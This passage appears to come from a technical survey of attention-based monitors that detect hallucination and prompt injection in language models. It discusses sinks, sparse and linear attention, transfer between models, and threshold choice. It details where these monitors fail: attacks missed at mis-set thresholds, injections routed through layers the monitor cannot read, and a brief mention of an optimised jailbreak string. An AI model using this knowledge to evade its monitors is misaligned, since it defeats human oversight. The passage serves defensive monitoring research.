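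Here a missing weight carries some information, because the indexer could have selected the token. DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the full attention distribution, combined across heads, so it should mostly drop tokens that would have received little weight. But the dropped weights can still matter, as they did with FlashInspect's cutoff. In that example, a head gave 5,000 prompt tokens 0.0001 each and 1,000 generated tokens 0.0005 each, for a lookback ratio of 0.17. If the indexer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the largest weights, it keeps all the generated tokens but only 1,048 prompt tokens. Softmax then scales up the remaining weights, and the prompt's share of the attention falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

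The effect on the lookback ratio depends on which tokens the monitor counts. Averaging the prompt's attention over all 5,000 prompt tokens gives a ratio of 0.04, while averaging over only the 1,048 selected ones gives 0.17 again, because softmax scales all the selected weights by the same factor. The match is exact only because the prompt tokens in this example have equal weights. Normally the indexer would keep the prompt tokens with the largest weights, and averaging over those alone would make the ratio too high.

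*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a variant that selects whole blocks of tokens separately for each group of heads that shares keys and values. Two heads in the same layer can therefore attend to different parts of the text. MiniMax-M3 uses this method in 57 of its 60 layers. A monitor for this model must have each group's selection to count the tokens that the group's heads can attend to.

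Tan and colleagues note that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuse one layer's selection in later layers. If that selection leaves out the user's instruction, the focus score drops in several layers at once, and a monitor that averages heads across these layers counts the same omission several times.

The indexer scores every token, but its scores are not a direct substitute for attention weights. They do not pass through softmax, and DeepSeek's indexer gives each token one score for the whole layer instead of one per head. No published monitor seems to use these scores.

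### Compressed tokens

In DeepSeek-V4, most attention weights don't belong to single tokens. The model interleaves two kinds of layer (DeepSeek, 2026). One merges every four tokens into one cache entry and selects the best 512 or 1,024 entries, depending on the size of the model. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of them. Both also attend to the last 128 tokens individually. The smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Its other two layers use only a sliding window, so no layer gives a separate weight to every earlier token.

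This is a problem wherever an entry crosses the boundary between two parts of the prompt. Suppose a prompt starts with a 100-token instruction, followed by an email. The first 128-token entry contains the whole instruction and the first 28 tokens of the email. If a head gives this entry a weight of 0.20, a monitor could divide it by token count, assigning 0.156 to the instruction and 0.044 to the email. But the model mixes the tokens unevenly, computing a separate set of shares for each of the 512 numbers in the entry, so there is no single correct way to divide the weight.

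The four-token entries cause smaller errors, though each draws on eight tokens because neighbouring entries overlap. A recent token can also count twice, once by itself and once as part of an entry.

The lookback ratio should be less affected than the focus score because it compares two long stretches of text. A 4,000-token prompt fills 31 entries of 128 tokens and shares one more with the answer. The monitor has to divide by the number of tokens, not the number of entries. For the focus score, an operator could pad the text so that the instruction ends at a multiple of 128. This would remove mixed entries from the 128-token layers, but it would also change the prompt.

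### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. Many heads then use the first position as an attention sink, and that position often holds a beginning-of-text token with no content of its own. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components, but models lacking any one of these components still develop sinks. Sinks are therefore likely to appear in many designs.

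Some developers have added an explicit alternative, a learned sink. Each head learns one extra number, which enters the softmax denominator but does not belong to any token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified form is

weight on a token = e^(its score) / (e^(sink) + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

A head with a learned sink can give little or no attention to all the tokens. Its weights also depend on the overall level of the scores, not only the differences between them. With a sink of 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights that add up to 0.60, while scores of 12, 11 and 10 give weights that add up to almost exactly 1.

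A learned sink and a beginning-of-text token have different effects on the lookback ratio. Suppose a head without a sink puts 0.6 of its attention on a 1,000-token prompt and 0.4 on 100 generated tokens. The table shows what happens when a sink takes part of this attention and the rest stays divided in the same proportion.

| Case | Share on the prompt | Share on the answer | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
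| No sink | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Learned sink takes 47% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Beginning-of-text token takes 47% and counts as prompt | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Beginning-of-text token takes 90% and counts as prompt | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

The learned sink lies outside both texts and reduces both shares by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. A monitor that used the raw prompt share would instead record a fall from 0.60 to 0.32, although the head still divides its remaining attention in the same way. The beginning-of-text token adds its weight only to the prompt, which raises the ratio. In the last row, the head puts hardly any attention on the content of either text, but its ratio is 0.71, which could be misread as heavy reliance on the prompt. Excluding the token from the prompt brings the ratio back to 0.13.

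With a learned sink, the answer's share also can't be computed as 1 minus the prompt's. For the learned sink in the table, that method would put the answer's share at 0.68 instead of 0.21, and the lookback ratio would be 0.04. The kernel must either keep a second running sum for the answer or leave the sink out of the denominator.

A learned sink also leaves the focus score unchanged. If a head puts 0.30 on the instruction and 0.10 on the data for a clean prompt, and a sink halves both, the score is still 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. A beginning-of-text token makes no difference either, provided that the monitor counts it as neither instruction nor data. If the monitor instead treats everything before the data as the instruction, a token with a weight of 0.50 raises the clean prompt's score from 0.75 to 0.89. The score of an attacked prompt with 0.12 on the instruction and 0.28 on the data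 rises from 0.30 to 0.69, so a threshold of 0.50 would no longer catch the attack.

A model with a learned sink can still have the ordinary kind. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports beginning-of-text sinks in gpt-oss, particularly in the middle layers. Their strength alternates from layer to layer, possibly because the windowed layers can't reach the start of a long text. A monitor for gpt-oss therefore has to handle both kinds of sink.

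Sinks can also appear elsewhere in the text, and a sink inside the external data would lower the focus score even if the data were harmless. *AgentWatcher* (2026) presents a monitor that traces an agent's action back to the passage that caused it. The monitor searches for a short stretch with very high attention weights and then widens it, because other words in the same injected instruction may have low weights.

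Discarding sink weights may lose useful information. SinkProbe, the detector from *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), scored 0.004 to 0.044 higher than Lookback Lens on six sets of questions with Llama-3.2-3B, though several of these gaps were smaller than the reported variation between runs. A monitor could record the weight on the beginning-of-text token as a separate feature, so the classifier can use it without distorting the lookback ratio.

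Another way to reduce sinks is to add gates, which multiply a head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that gates cut the attention on the first token from 47% to under 5% in experiments by Qiu and colleagues. The attention weights still add up to 1, but they become a poorer guide to influence. A head may put 0.80 of its attention on the instruction and still contribute almost nothing if its gate values are near 0. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B gate the layers that have attention weights. Multiplying each head's statistic by its average gate value might help, but that would need testing.

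### Layers without attention weights

Linear-attention layers do not store a key and a value for each token. They store a matrix of fixed size, called the state. In the simplest version, the layer multiplies each new token's key and value together to form a matrix, adds it to the state, and then multiplies the state by the query. The output equals

Σ (query · key) × value

summed over all tokens so far. The products of query and key look like attention weights, but without softmax they can be negative and do not have to add up to 1. If they came to 0.5 for the prompt and −0.2 for the answer, the prompt's "share" would be 0.5/0.3, or 167%.

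Linear-attention layers in current models, such as Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 and Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3, let old content fade or overwrite it, so a token's influence depends on what comes after it. A monitor cannot easily reconstruct that influence, because the layer keeps only a fixed-size state and a short window of recent inputs. State-space layers, such as those in Mamba, also compress the text into a fixed-size state, although their update rules come from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

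Models usually mix these layers with ones that can still look up individual tokens. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every full one, and Kimi-Linear has 20 linear layers and seven with latent attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports 69 linear layers and 24 latent-attention layers in Kimi K3, where every fourth layer and the last one have attention weights. (K3 also lets layers attend to the output of earlier layers, but those weights range over layers, not tokens, so they are no use for either statistic.)

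Such a model can still have enough heads to monitor. Kimi's model card lists 96 heads, so the 24 latent-attention layers of K3 would have 2,304, twice as many as all the layers of Qwen3-8B. But the monitor no longer has a complete record of how information moves between tokens. Suppose a linear layer carries an injected instruction into the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, and the last token attends to those tokens in a later layer. The focus score excludes the formatting tokens because they belong to neither the instruction nor the data, so it may stay high while the model follows the attacker. In an ordinary model, the first transfer would at least appear in the formatting tokens' rows of attention weights, although Attention Tracker doesn't use those rows.

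The missing layers may matter less if the remaining ones do most of the exact retrieval. Tan and colleagues report that full-attention layers usually retrieve specific tokens while linear layers carry a compressed history. A focus score from the few full-attention layers could then be as informative as one from a whole ordinary model, and take less time to extract.

Activation probes avoid the problem because every layer produces hidden states. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares several prompt-injection detectors on a hybrid Qwen model in which only every fourth layer, from 3 to 39, has full attention. An adapted version of PIShield, a probe that reads the hidden state of the last prompt token, worked best at layer 24. If both sets of layer numbers start from zero, layer 24 uses linear attention and has no attention weights for a monitor to read.

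### Tests on newer designs

Most of the evidence on overhead and on transfer between models comes from models with ordinary attention, such as the Llama models used to time FlashInspect and LEMON. Volodichev and colleagues include two newer hybrid models, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-7B, in their comparison, but only as judges that read the text.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also applies Attention Tracker to the hybrid Qwen model and to a Gemma model with 30 attention layers. It selects heads separately for each model and uses eager attention. The method can therefore run on a hybrid model, at least in research code.

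The clearest positive result comes from *HALMES* (2026), a detector that uses attention patterns to find false statements in a model's descriptions of images. After retraining for Qwen3.5-9B, it reached an AUROC of 0.88, with a false-positive rate of 19%. Using the detector to trigger each of five existing correction methods reduced the model's mentions of objects that were not in the picture. Some useful signal therefore survives in a model where three quarters of the layers have no attention weights. But a monitor that wrongly flags about a fifth of the correct cases would be hard to use for alarms, and the test used images, not documents or injected instructions.

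Nobody seems to have published a test of the lookback ratio or the focus score on DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax-M3 or Kimi K3. Both statistics are probably hardest to compute on DeepSeek-V4, because a monitor would first need a rule for dividing the weight on a compressed entry.

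## Why the same head does a different job in another model

Two models can have the same design and still need different monitors. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so both have a head 13 in layer 30, but the two heads behave very differently. A monitor that identifies its heads by number can therefore stop working when an operator replaces one model with another.

### Corresponding heads

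Heads in two models correspond if they do the same job, even if their index numbers differ. For an attention-based monitor, a head's job is its pattern of attention weights. Suppose both models read the same prompt. Head 5 in model A puts 0.60 of its attention on the user's instruction, while in model B, head 5 puts 0.03 there and head 19 puts 0.58. If this holds for many prompts, A's head 5 corresponds to B's head 19.

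*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads' attention matrices to test whether two teams that train the same design on the same data get the same heads. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, compare learned parameters instead. For each pair of heads, they measure the distance between the query-key products and the distance between the value-output products, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Neither method matches heads by their index numbers.

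### Why a head's number is arbitrary

After each head has mixed its values, the layer multiplies the result by that head's own block of a learned output matrix and adds up the products. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the order of the heads doesn't matter because they are summed.

Suppose two heads produce the numbers 3 and 5, and their output blocks are 2 and 10. The layer's output is

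3 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 56

If the heads swap positions along with their blocks, the sum is 5 × 10 + 3 × 2, which is still 56. If only the heads swap, the sum becomes 5 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 40, so the layer's output changes.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a numerical check on a layer with two heads of four numbers each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight numbers, exactly 1,152 left the output unchanged. These were the orders that kept each head's numbers together (24 orders within the first head × 24 within the second × 2 for swapping the heads). Whole heads can therefore swap places without changing the output.

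A layer with 32 heads has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent arrangements. Models where several heads share one set of keys and values have fewer, because those heads have to stay together.

Training doesn't favor any particular ordering of the heads within a layer, because it starts from random parameters drawn in the same way for every head. Suppose one training run produces an instruction-reading head at number 5. If the run had started with the parameters of heads 5 and 19 swapped, it would have gone through the same steps and produced that head at number 19. Both starting points are equally likely, so if a second, separately trained model develops the same kind of head in the same layer of 32 heads, the chance that it has the same number is only 1 in 32.

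Layers can't trade places in this way, because each one works on the output of the one before, so their order affects the result. A layer's number therefore carries some information, but models differ in depth. Layer 20 is five eighths of the way through a 32-layer model but only halfway through a 40-layer one. In one of their baselines, Bar-Shalom and colleagues match layers by relative depth, a reasonable but inexact method that pairs layer 20 of 32 with layer 25 of 40.

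The problem is harder for activation probes. Li and Shen show that a transformer computes the same function if all its hidden states are rotated and its parameters are adjusted to compensate. Each number in the rotated hidden state is then a mixture of all the old ones, so a probe's learned coefficients no longer fit. The rotation doesn't change the attention weights. In principle, a monitor that uses attention weights should therefore be easier to carry over to another model, since the attention weights of equivalent models differ only in which head produces them.

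Separately trained models also differ in ways that no rearrangement can undo. Averaging two models' parameters normally ruins both. When Li and Shen aligned the models first, averaging did almost no damage to language models with 160 million parameters, but it still did some damage to models with billions.

### Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same word

Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured the mismatch on a task from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with their unsupported passages marked. Both models had to describe a restaurant in Santa Barbara from a structured record. The record listed different hours for different days and none for Monday, but both models wrote that the restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday. The researchers compared the two models' lookback ratios head by head at the word "Sunday".

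The ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had almost no linear relationship across the 1,024 positions, with a correlation of 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, for example, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B. For 104 unsupported words that both models had produced, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

Each model processed its own answer, so differences in the text may explain some of the mismatch. Running both models on the same answer would have separated this effect from differences between the models. Even so, a classifier with one coefficient per head position can't work with correlations this low.

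Suppose a classifier has a coefficient of +4 for head 1 and −4 for head 2, and a supported passage gives ratios of 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 1.6, which the logistic function converts to an 83% probability that the passage is supported. In a model where the two heads' roles are swapped, the same passage gives a weighted sum of −1.6 and a probability of 17%.

### Moving Lookback Lens from 7B to 13B

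Chuang and colleagues faced this problem in 2024, when they applied their Llama-2-7B classifier to Llama-2-13B. The larger model has 1,600 heads instead of 1,024, and the researchers saw no obvious way to pair the two sets. So they ran both models on answers the 7B model had written and fitted a linear regression that predicts each 7B ratio from all the 13B ratios. They then applied the old classifier to the predicted ratios.

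They describe this as transfer without retraining, which is true only in that it needs no new labels. In effect, the method fits new coefficients using unlabelled text. The regression and the classifier's weighted sum are both linear, so together they amount to a new weighted sum over the 13B heads. For example, if the classifier gives a 7B head a coefficient of 2, and the regression predicts that head's ratio as 0.5 times one 13B ratio plus 0.3 times another, then those two 13B heads get coefficients of 1.0 and 0.6.

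The table gives AUROC on the 13B model for a classifier trained on that model and for the one moved from 7B.

| Training task → test task | Marked passages, trained on 13B | Marked passages, moved from 7B | Eight-token windows, trained on 13B | Eight-token windows, moved from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
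| Questions → questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

Moving the classifier to the 13B model lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.13 when passages were already marked. The move made little difference with the sliding window that a live monitor would need, but even the classifier trained on 13B performed poorly in that setting.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations at each step of an answer. On the 7B model, this raised the share of fully supported news summaries by 9.6 percentage points. On the 13B model, the transferred classifier raised it by 3.2 points. When the task changed as well as the model, they saw no significant improvement.

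Llama-2-7B and 13B are closely related and use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Pairing ratios is harder when the tokenizers differ. For example, Llama-2 splits "Thursday" into three tokens, while Mistral-7B keeps it as one.

### How LEMON treats heads as unordered

LEMON avoids matching heads altogether. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed it so that renumbering the heads within a layer cannot change its score.

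LEMON first turns the text into a graph. The whole prompt becomes one point, and each group of eight tokens in the answer becomes another. Each link carries a grid of attention weights with one cell per head, 32 by 32 for Llama-2-7B. LEMON discards weights below 0.1, so it can't detect attention spread thinly over a long prompt. Each point carries the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

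In the simpler of LEMON's two versions, one small neural network processes every cell of the grid in the same way. It follows how each head's attention develops from point to point, without combining different heads. Only at the end does LEMON average the results over all heads and convert the average to a score:

score = g(average over all heads of f(pattern of that head))

Here f and g are learned functions, and every head uses the same f. Renumbering the heads has no effect because an average doesn't depend on order. An average can also be taken over any number of heads, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues could apply LEMON unchanged to models with 270 to 1,600 heads.

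Applying f to each weight before averaging preserves information that a plain average would lose. Suppose one model has two heads with weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and another has two heads with weights of 0.45 each. The plain average is 0.45 for both models. If f squares each weight, the averages are 0.325 and 0.203, which distinguishes one strongly focused head from two moderate ones.

This version doesn't depend on layer numbers either. The second version lets heads and layers exchange information before the final average, but it still doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered.

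### Results on models the monitor has not seen

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used six models: Llama-2-7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. They trained each monitor on labelled answers from five models and tested it on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The tasks were summarising news, answering questions from passages and describing businesses from records. People had labelled the answers from the two Llama models and Mistral-7B. For the other three, the researchers used labels from Qwen2.5-32B, another language model.

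The table shows mean AUROC for unsupported content. The last two columns average the published results for the three models in each group.

| Monitor | All six models | Human labels | Labels from Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.522 |
| Lookback ratios after matching heads | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.598 | 0.592 | 0.603 |
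| LEMON, simpler version | 0.694 | 0.730 | 0.658 |

Lookback ratios and hidden states performed at about chance, as the permutation argument predicts. This doesn't rule out transferring hidden states between models, because the probe used layer 24 of every model, whatever its depth, without aligning the hidden states. Bar-Shalom and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps can relate them.

The head-matching baseline was also fairly crude. For each layer, it calculated every head's average lookback ratio and paired the heads whose averages were closest, but two heads with the same average can do different jobs. The new model's averages also came from only the single answer under test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not include Chuang and colleagues' regression, which used many texts that both models had processed, in this comparison.

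LEMON outperforms the other methods, but it still ranks about 31% of random pairs incorrectly. Replacing its symmetric network with an ordinary one lowered AUROC to 0.587. Much of the improvement therefore comes from ignoring head order.

Attention accounts for less of LEMON's advantage than the comparison with raw token probability suggests. LEMON scored an AUROC of 0.656 without token probabilities, and a network given only token probabilities scored 0.645, so the two sources are about equally useful alone. Adding attention weights to a network trained on token probabilities raises AUROC by about 0.05. This matters to customers of hosted services that return log-probabilities.

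The labels are another reason for caution. LEMON beat token probability by about 0.14 on the three models with human labels, but by only 0.05 on the three with machine labels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of the machine-labelled answers and found that the labelling model, Qwen2.5-32B, often marked supported statements as unsupported, especially in answers to questions and in business descriptions. Noisy labels could explain the smaller lead, but so could the fact that the machine-labelled models are newer.

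The held-out model usually had a close relative among the training models. LEMON scored highest on the two Llama models, each tested after LEMON had trained on the other. A harder test used ten other models, some from families not used in training, and questions without documents. LEMON's mean score was 0.67 to 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probability, though token probability did better on Phi-4-mini. Each result is based on at most 100 answers.

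LEMON still averaged 0.669 when trained on one model and tested on the other five, so it did not depend much on the variety of models in training.

For jailbreaks, the researchers added the same string of 119 characters, optimised to defeat safety training, to 3,000 harmful requests. The monitor read only the prompt and predicted whether the model would comply. The simple baseline averaged the last prompt token's attention to the instructions over all heads, much like Attention Tracker without its selection of heads. Its average score was 0.585, compared with 0.650 for LEMON's second version and 0.633 for the simpler one. The second version scored lower than the baseline on both Qwen models, the only two whose prompts contained a full system message. Because the experiment used a single string, it doesn't test whether LEMON would detect other kinds of jailbreak.

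Even with moderate accuracy, LEMON can be useful if an operator accepts shorter answers. In one experiment, the service stopped writing as soon as the score crossed a threshold. On questions answered by Llama-2-13B, it could deliver 90% of the text while cutting unsupported content by over 43%, and 73% of answers remained complete. This was LEMON's best combination of model and task, with an AUROC of 0.851.

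All 16 models date from 2023 to 2025, and the six used for training belong to families from 2023 and 2024. None has more than 13 billion parameters or uses linear-attention layers.

### What an operator has to rebuild

A monitor that uses selected heads needs a new list for each model. Ko and colleagues list 41 heads for Granite 3.1 8B, all in layers 6 to 19, with seven in layer 17 and none in layer 9.

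Granite 3.1 8B has 1,280 heads, with 32 in each of its 40 layers. If another model of the same size had 41 useful heads in unrelated positions, the Granite list would contain only one or two of them by chance. The monitor would still produce a focus score, but mostly from heads that may not react to an injected instruction.

A mismatch in size doesn't reliably reveal the mistake either. Qwen2.5-3B has only 16 heads per layer, so 18 of the 41 entries would point to heads that don't exist, but software that skipped the missing heads would run without an error. The other 23 entries would point to real heads with unknown jobs.

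vLLM Hook reads the list but doesn't create it. Ko and colleagues leave that step to the user, who can do it in ordinary research code before deployment. For Attention Tracker it is quick, since its selection rule needs only 30 clean prompts and their attacked copies. The new list also needs a new operating threshold.

Lookback Lens needs more data, because its classifier learns from thousands of labelled answers. Chuang and colleagues prefer answers that the monitored model wrote itself, since they expect its attention to be less meaningful on other text. A new model would therefore need new answers and new labels. GPT-4o labelled all their summaries and answers for only about $28, but labelling long agent sessions or using human experts would cost far more.

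LEMON is therefore most useful for a new model whose answers nobody has labelled yet. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested an adapted version that learns from labelled answers by the new model. With ten labelled examples, it scored 0.022 higher than a lookback classifier trained on the same examples. With more examples, the two performed about equally.

Ko and colleagues note that developers release new models every few weeks, so an operator who follows these releases would have to repeat the work often. A fine-tuned version of the same model is easier to handle. It starts from its parent's parameters, so its heads probably keep their numbers and much of their behaviour. The old list is a sensible first guess, which an operator can check by rerunning the 30 pairs of prompts.

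## Why a threshold tuned on one model or workload can fail on another

An operator who has found the right heads in a new model must still choose the focus score below which the monitor raises an alarm. The old threshold can be badly wrong even if the new heads separate attacked prompts from harmless ones as cleanly as the old heads did. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it measures only how the scores rank the prompts, while the error rates at a fixed threshold depend on the scores' actual values.

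### Three models with the same AUROC

Suppose the focus scores of three models follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each model's mean for attacked prompts is 0.20 below its mean for harmless ones. An operator tunes the monitor on model A and chooses a threshold of 0.484. This is 2.32 standard deviations below A's mean for harmless prompts, which gives 1% false alarms, and 1.68 standard deviations above its mean for attacked prompts, which gives 95% detection. The operator then uses the same threshold on models B and C.

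| Model | Mean, harmless | Mean, attacked | AUROC | False alarms at 0.484 | Attacks detected at 0.484 | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.998 | 1% | 95% | 0.484 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.998 | 75% | almost 100% | 0.334 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.998 | almost 0% | 9% | 0.634 |

With model B, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would have about 750,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and the operator would soon switch the monitor off. With model C, the monitor misses 91% of attacks, but this failure is harder to notice because the monitor rarely raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold by 0.15 for B and raising it by 0.15 for C would make the monitor work as well on both as it does on A.

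The same arithmetic applies to one model with two workloads. Short customer questions might produce A's scores, and long documents B's.

A monitor can also become less useful when attacks become rarer, even if its scores stay the same. If one prompt in 20 contains an attack, model A's threshold produces about 48 correct alarms and 10 false ones per 1,000 prompts, so 83% of alarms are correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 contains an attack, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but only about 9% of alarms are correct.

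### Attention Tracker at a fixed threshold

Attention Tracker's algorithm takes the threshold as an input, and Hung and colleagues reported only AUROC, so they did not have to choose one. Researchers who later ran the public code and counted errors found that the choice of threshold mattered a great deal.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested it with Qwen2-1.5B on two sets of prompts. The first, Open-Prompt-Injection, contains simple language tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. The second, which they built, contains multiple-choice exam questions, with 200 harmless samples and 1,000 attacked ones. AUROC was 1.00 on both sets, and the monitor raised no false alarms on either. It caught every attack in the first set but missed 69% of those in the second, the same failure as model C's. Since the ranking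 was almost perfect, a higher threshold would have caught nearly all of them, but an operator would have needed labelled exam questions to find it.

The problem also occurs in detectors that don't monitor attention. In the same test, PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the first set but flagged 89% of the harmless samples. Jia and colleagues conclude that researchers should report false alarms and missed attacks, because a high AUROC does not guarantee that anyone can find the right threshold before deployment.

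*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran Attention Tracker on a wider range of workloads, again with Qwen2-1.5B. The first four rows of the table cover short texts, and the last two cover long documents of up to 10,000 words.

| Workload | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language tasks (Open-Prompt-Injection) | 0% | 53% |
| Questions and tasks with a supporting text (Dolly) | 0% | 76% |
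| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0% | 59% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about several articles (Musique) | 99% | 0% |
| Questions about long narratives (NarrativeQA) | 98% | 0% |

On the same model, the monitor never raised an alarm for the yes-or-no questions but nearly always raised one for the long documents. It detected every attack in the long documents, but because it flagged nearly all of them, this didn't show that it could distinguish attacks from harmless inputs.

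Zou and colleagues also varied the threshold on the four short workloads and found no single value that kept both kinds of error low on all of them. A monitor that ranks well can still fail this way if each workload needs its own threshold. Jia and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.00, which suggests that this was at least part of the problem for the multiple-choice questions.

The two studies' results differ on Open-Prompt-Injection, where Jia and colleagues found that no attacks were missed and Zou and colleagues found that 53% were. Jia and colleagues used one attack, which combines several tricks, whereas the 53% is an average over eight attacks, some of them optimised by an algorithm. The thresholds may also have differed, since Zou and colleagues do not state theirs. Zou and colleagues also promote a competing detector, PIShield, which reads hidden states. It did much better, with false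 alarms on at most 2% of any workload and at most 6% of attacks missed. They had trained it on 20,000 examples, half of them containing attacks, and deliberately included texts of up to 10,000 words. TaskTracker, another detector based on hidden states, raised false alarms on 86% and 71% of the long documents, so reading hidden states instead of attention weights does not by itself solve the problem.

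### Agent tasks and AttnDA

In these two tests, moving the threshold could often have helped. Kawasaki and Lee found a more serious failure on agent tasks, where the monitor even ranked inputs poorly. They ran Attention Tracker on the five models that Hung and colleagues had used: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma-2-9B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. They initially selected each model's attention heads with synthetic sentences, as Hung and colleagues had, and then tested the monitor on four datasets.

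The deepset dataset contains short, flat prompts. AgentDojo hides injections in the results that an agent's tools return during banking and office-messaging tasks. InjecAgent covers a wider range of tools, and LLMail-Inject contains emails from a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. For the agent tasks, Kawasaki and Lee treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the external data.

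They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses the same focus scores but replaces the plain average over selected heads with a weighted sum over all heads. The weight of a head is

(mean score under attack − mean harmless score) / (sum of the two variances)

with a small correction that keeps the weight from becoming extreme when the variances are tiny. A head counts for more if an attack changes its score a lot, and for less if the score is noisy. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

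| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, trained on the same dataset | AttnDA, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was close to chance on most models. The exception was Gemma, where it scored 0.83. On Qwen it scored 0.39, which means that attacked prompts tended to have higher focus scores than harmless ones. AttnDA scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on other AgentDojo samples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when they trained it on one of the other three datasets.

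A monitor with an AUROC of 0.57 is not useful at any threshold. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, as in the three-model example, it would catch about 2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 45%, and one with an AUROC of 0.97 about 63%. AttnDA's best result on AgentDojo could therefore leave more than half of the attacks undetected. The study varies the workload but reports AUROC, not error rates at a fixed threshold, so these detection rates are only estimates.

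The data also support only limited conclusions. Kawasaki and Lee had to split their 51 AgentDojo samples between training and testing. Resampling the test prompts gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for AttnDA's score of 0.94, but that interval does not include the uncertainty from training on so few samples. InjecAgent has 992 attacked samples but only 16 harmless ones. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the research, and Kawasaki gives a company email address. However, Attention Tracker beat their own method, AttnDA, on deepset and LLMail-Inject.

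Kawasaki and Lee also trained a probe on the hidden states of each model's last layer. It scored 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained on that dataset, but averaged 0.58 across all the tests that used different datasets for training and testing, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker. In the earlier Lookback Lens results, attention features also transferred better between tasks than hidden states did. But Kawasaki and Lee's choice of layer may have put their probe at a disadvantage, since Zou and colleagues found that the last layer was not the best one for detecting injections.

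A more flexible classifier transferred worse. AttnDA treats each head separately, but Kawasaki and Lee also tried a version for Qwen that accounts for how every pair of heads varies together. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so this version has to estimate 112,896 numbers from part of a 51-sample dataset. It scored 0.92 on AgentDojo, slightly above AttnDA's 0.88 on the same model, but only 0.41 on InjecAgent, where AttnDA scored 0.84.

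### How input length changes the focus score

Every extra data token adds something to the denominator of the focus score, even if it is harmless. Suppose the exponentials of a head's attention scores add up to 30 for the instruction, and each data token contributes 0.1. With 100 data tokens, the focus score is

30 / (30 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.75

With 1,000 data tokens, it is 30/(30 + 100) = 0.23. At model A's threshold of 0.484, every harmless document longer than about 320 tokens would trigger an alarm.

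Hung and colleagues tested this effect by giving Llama-3 the same instruction with data of different lengths. Attention on the instruction fell much more slowly than the length grew, and they concluded that length has minimal impact. Real heads may well behave better than the one in the example, because they can ignore most of a long text. But even a slow decline matters if it pushes scores across the threshold. Model B's scores on harmless inputs are only 0.15 below model A's, which is enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 75%. Zou and colleagues observed a false-alarm rate near 100% on long documents, which fits this explanation.

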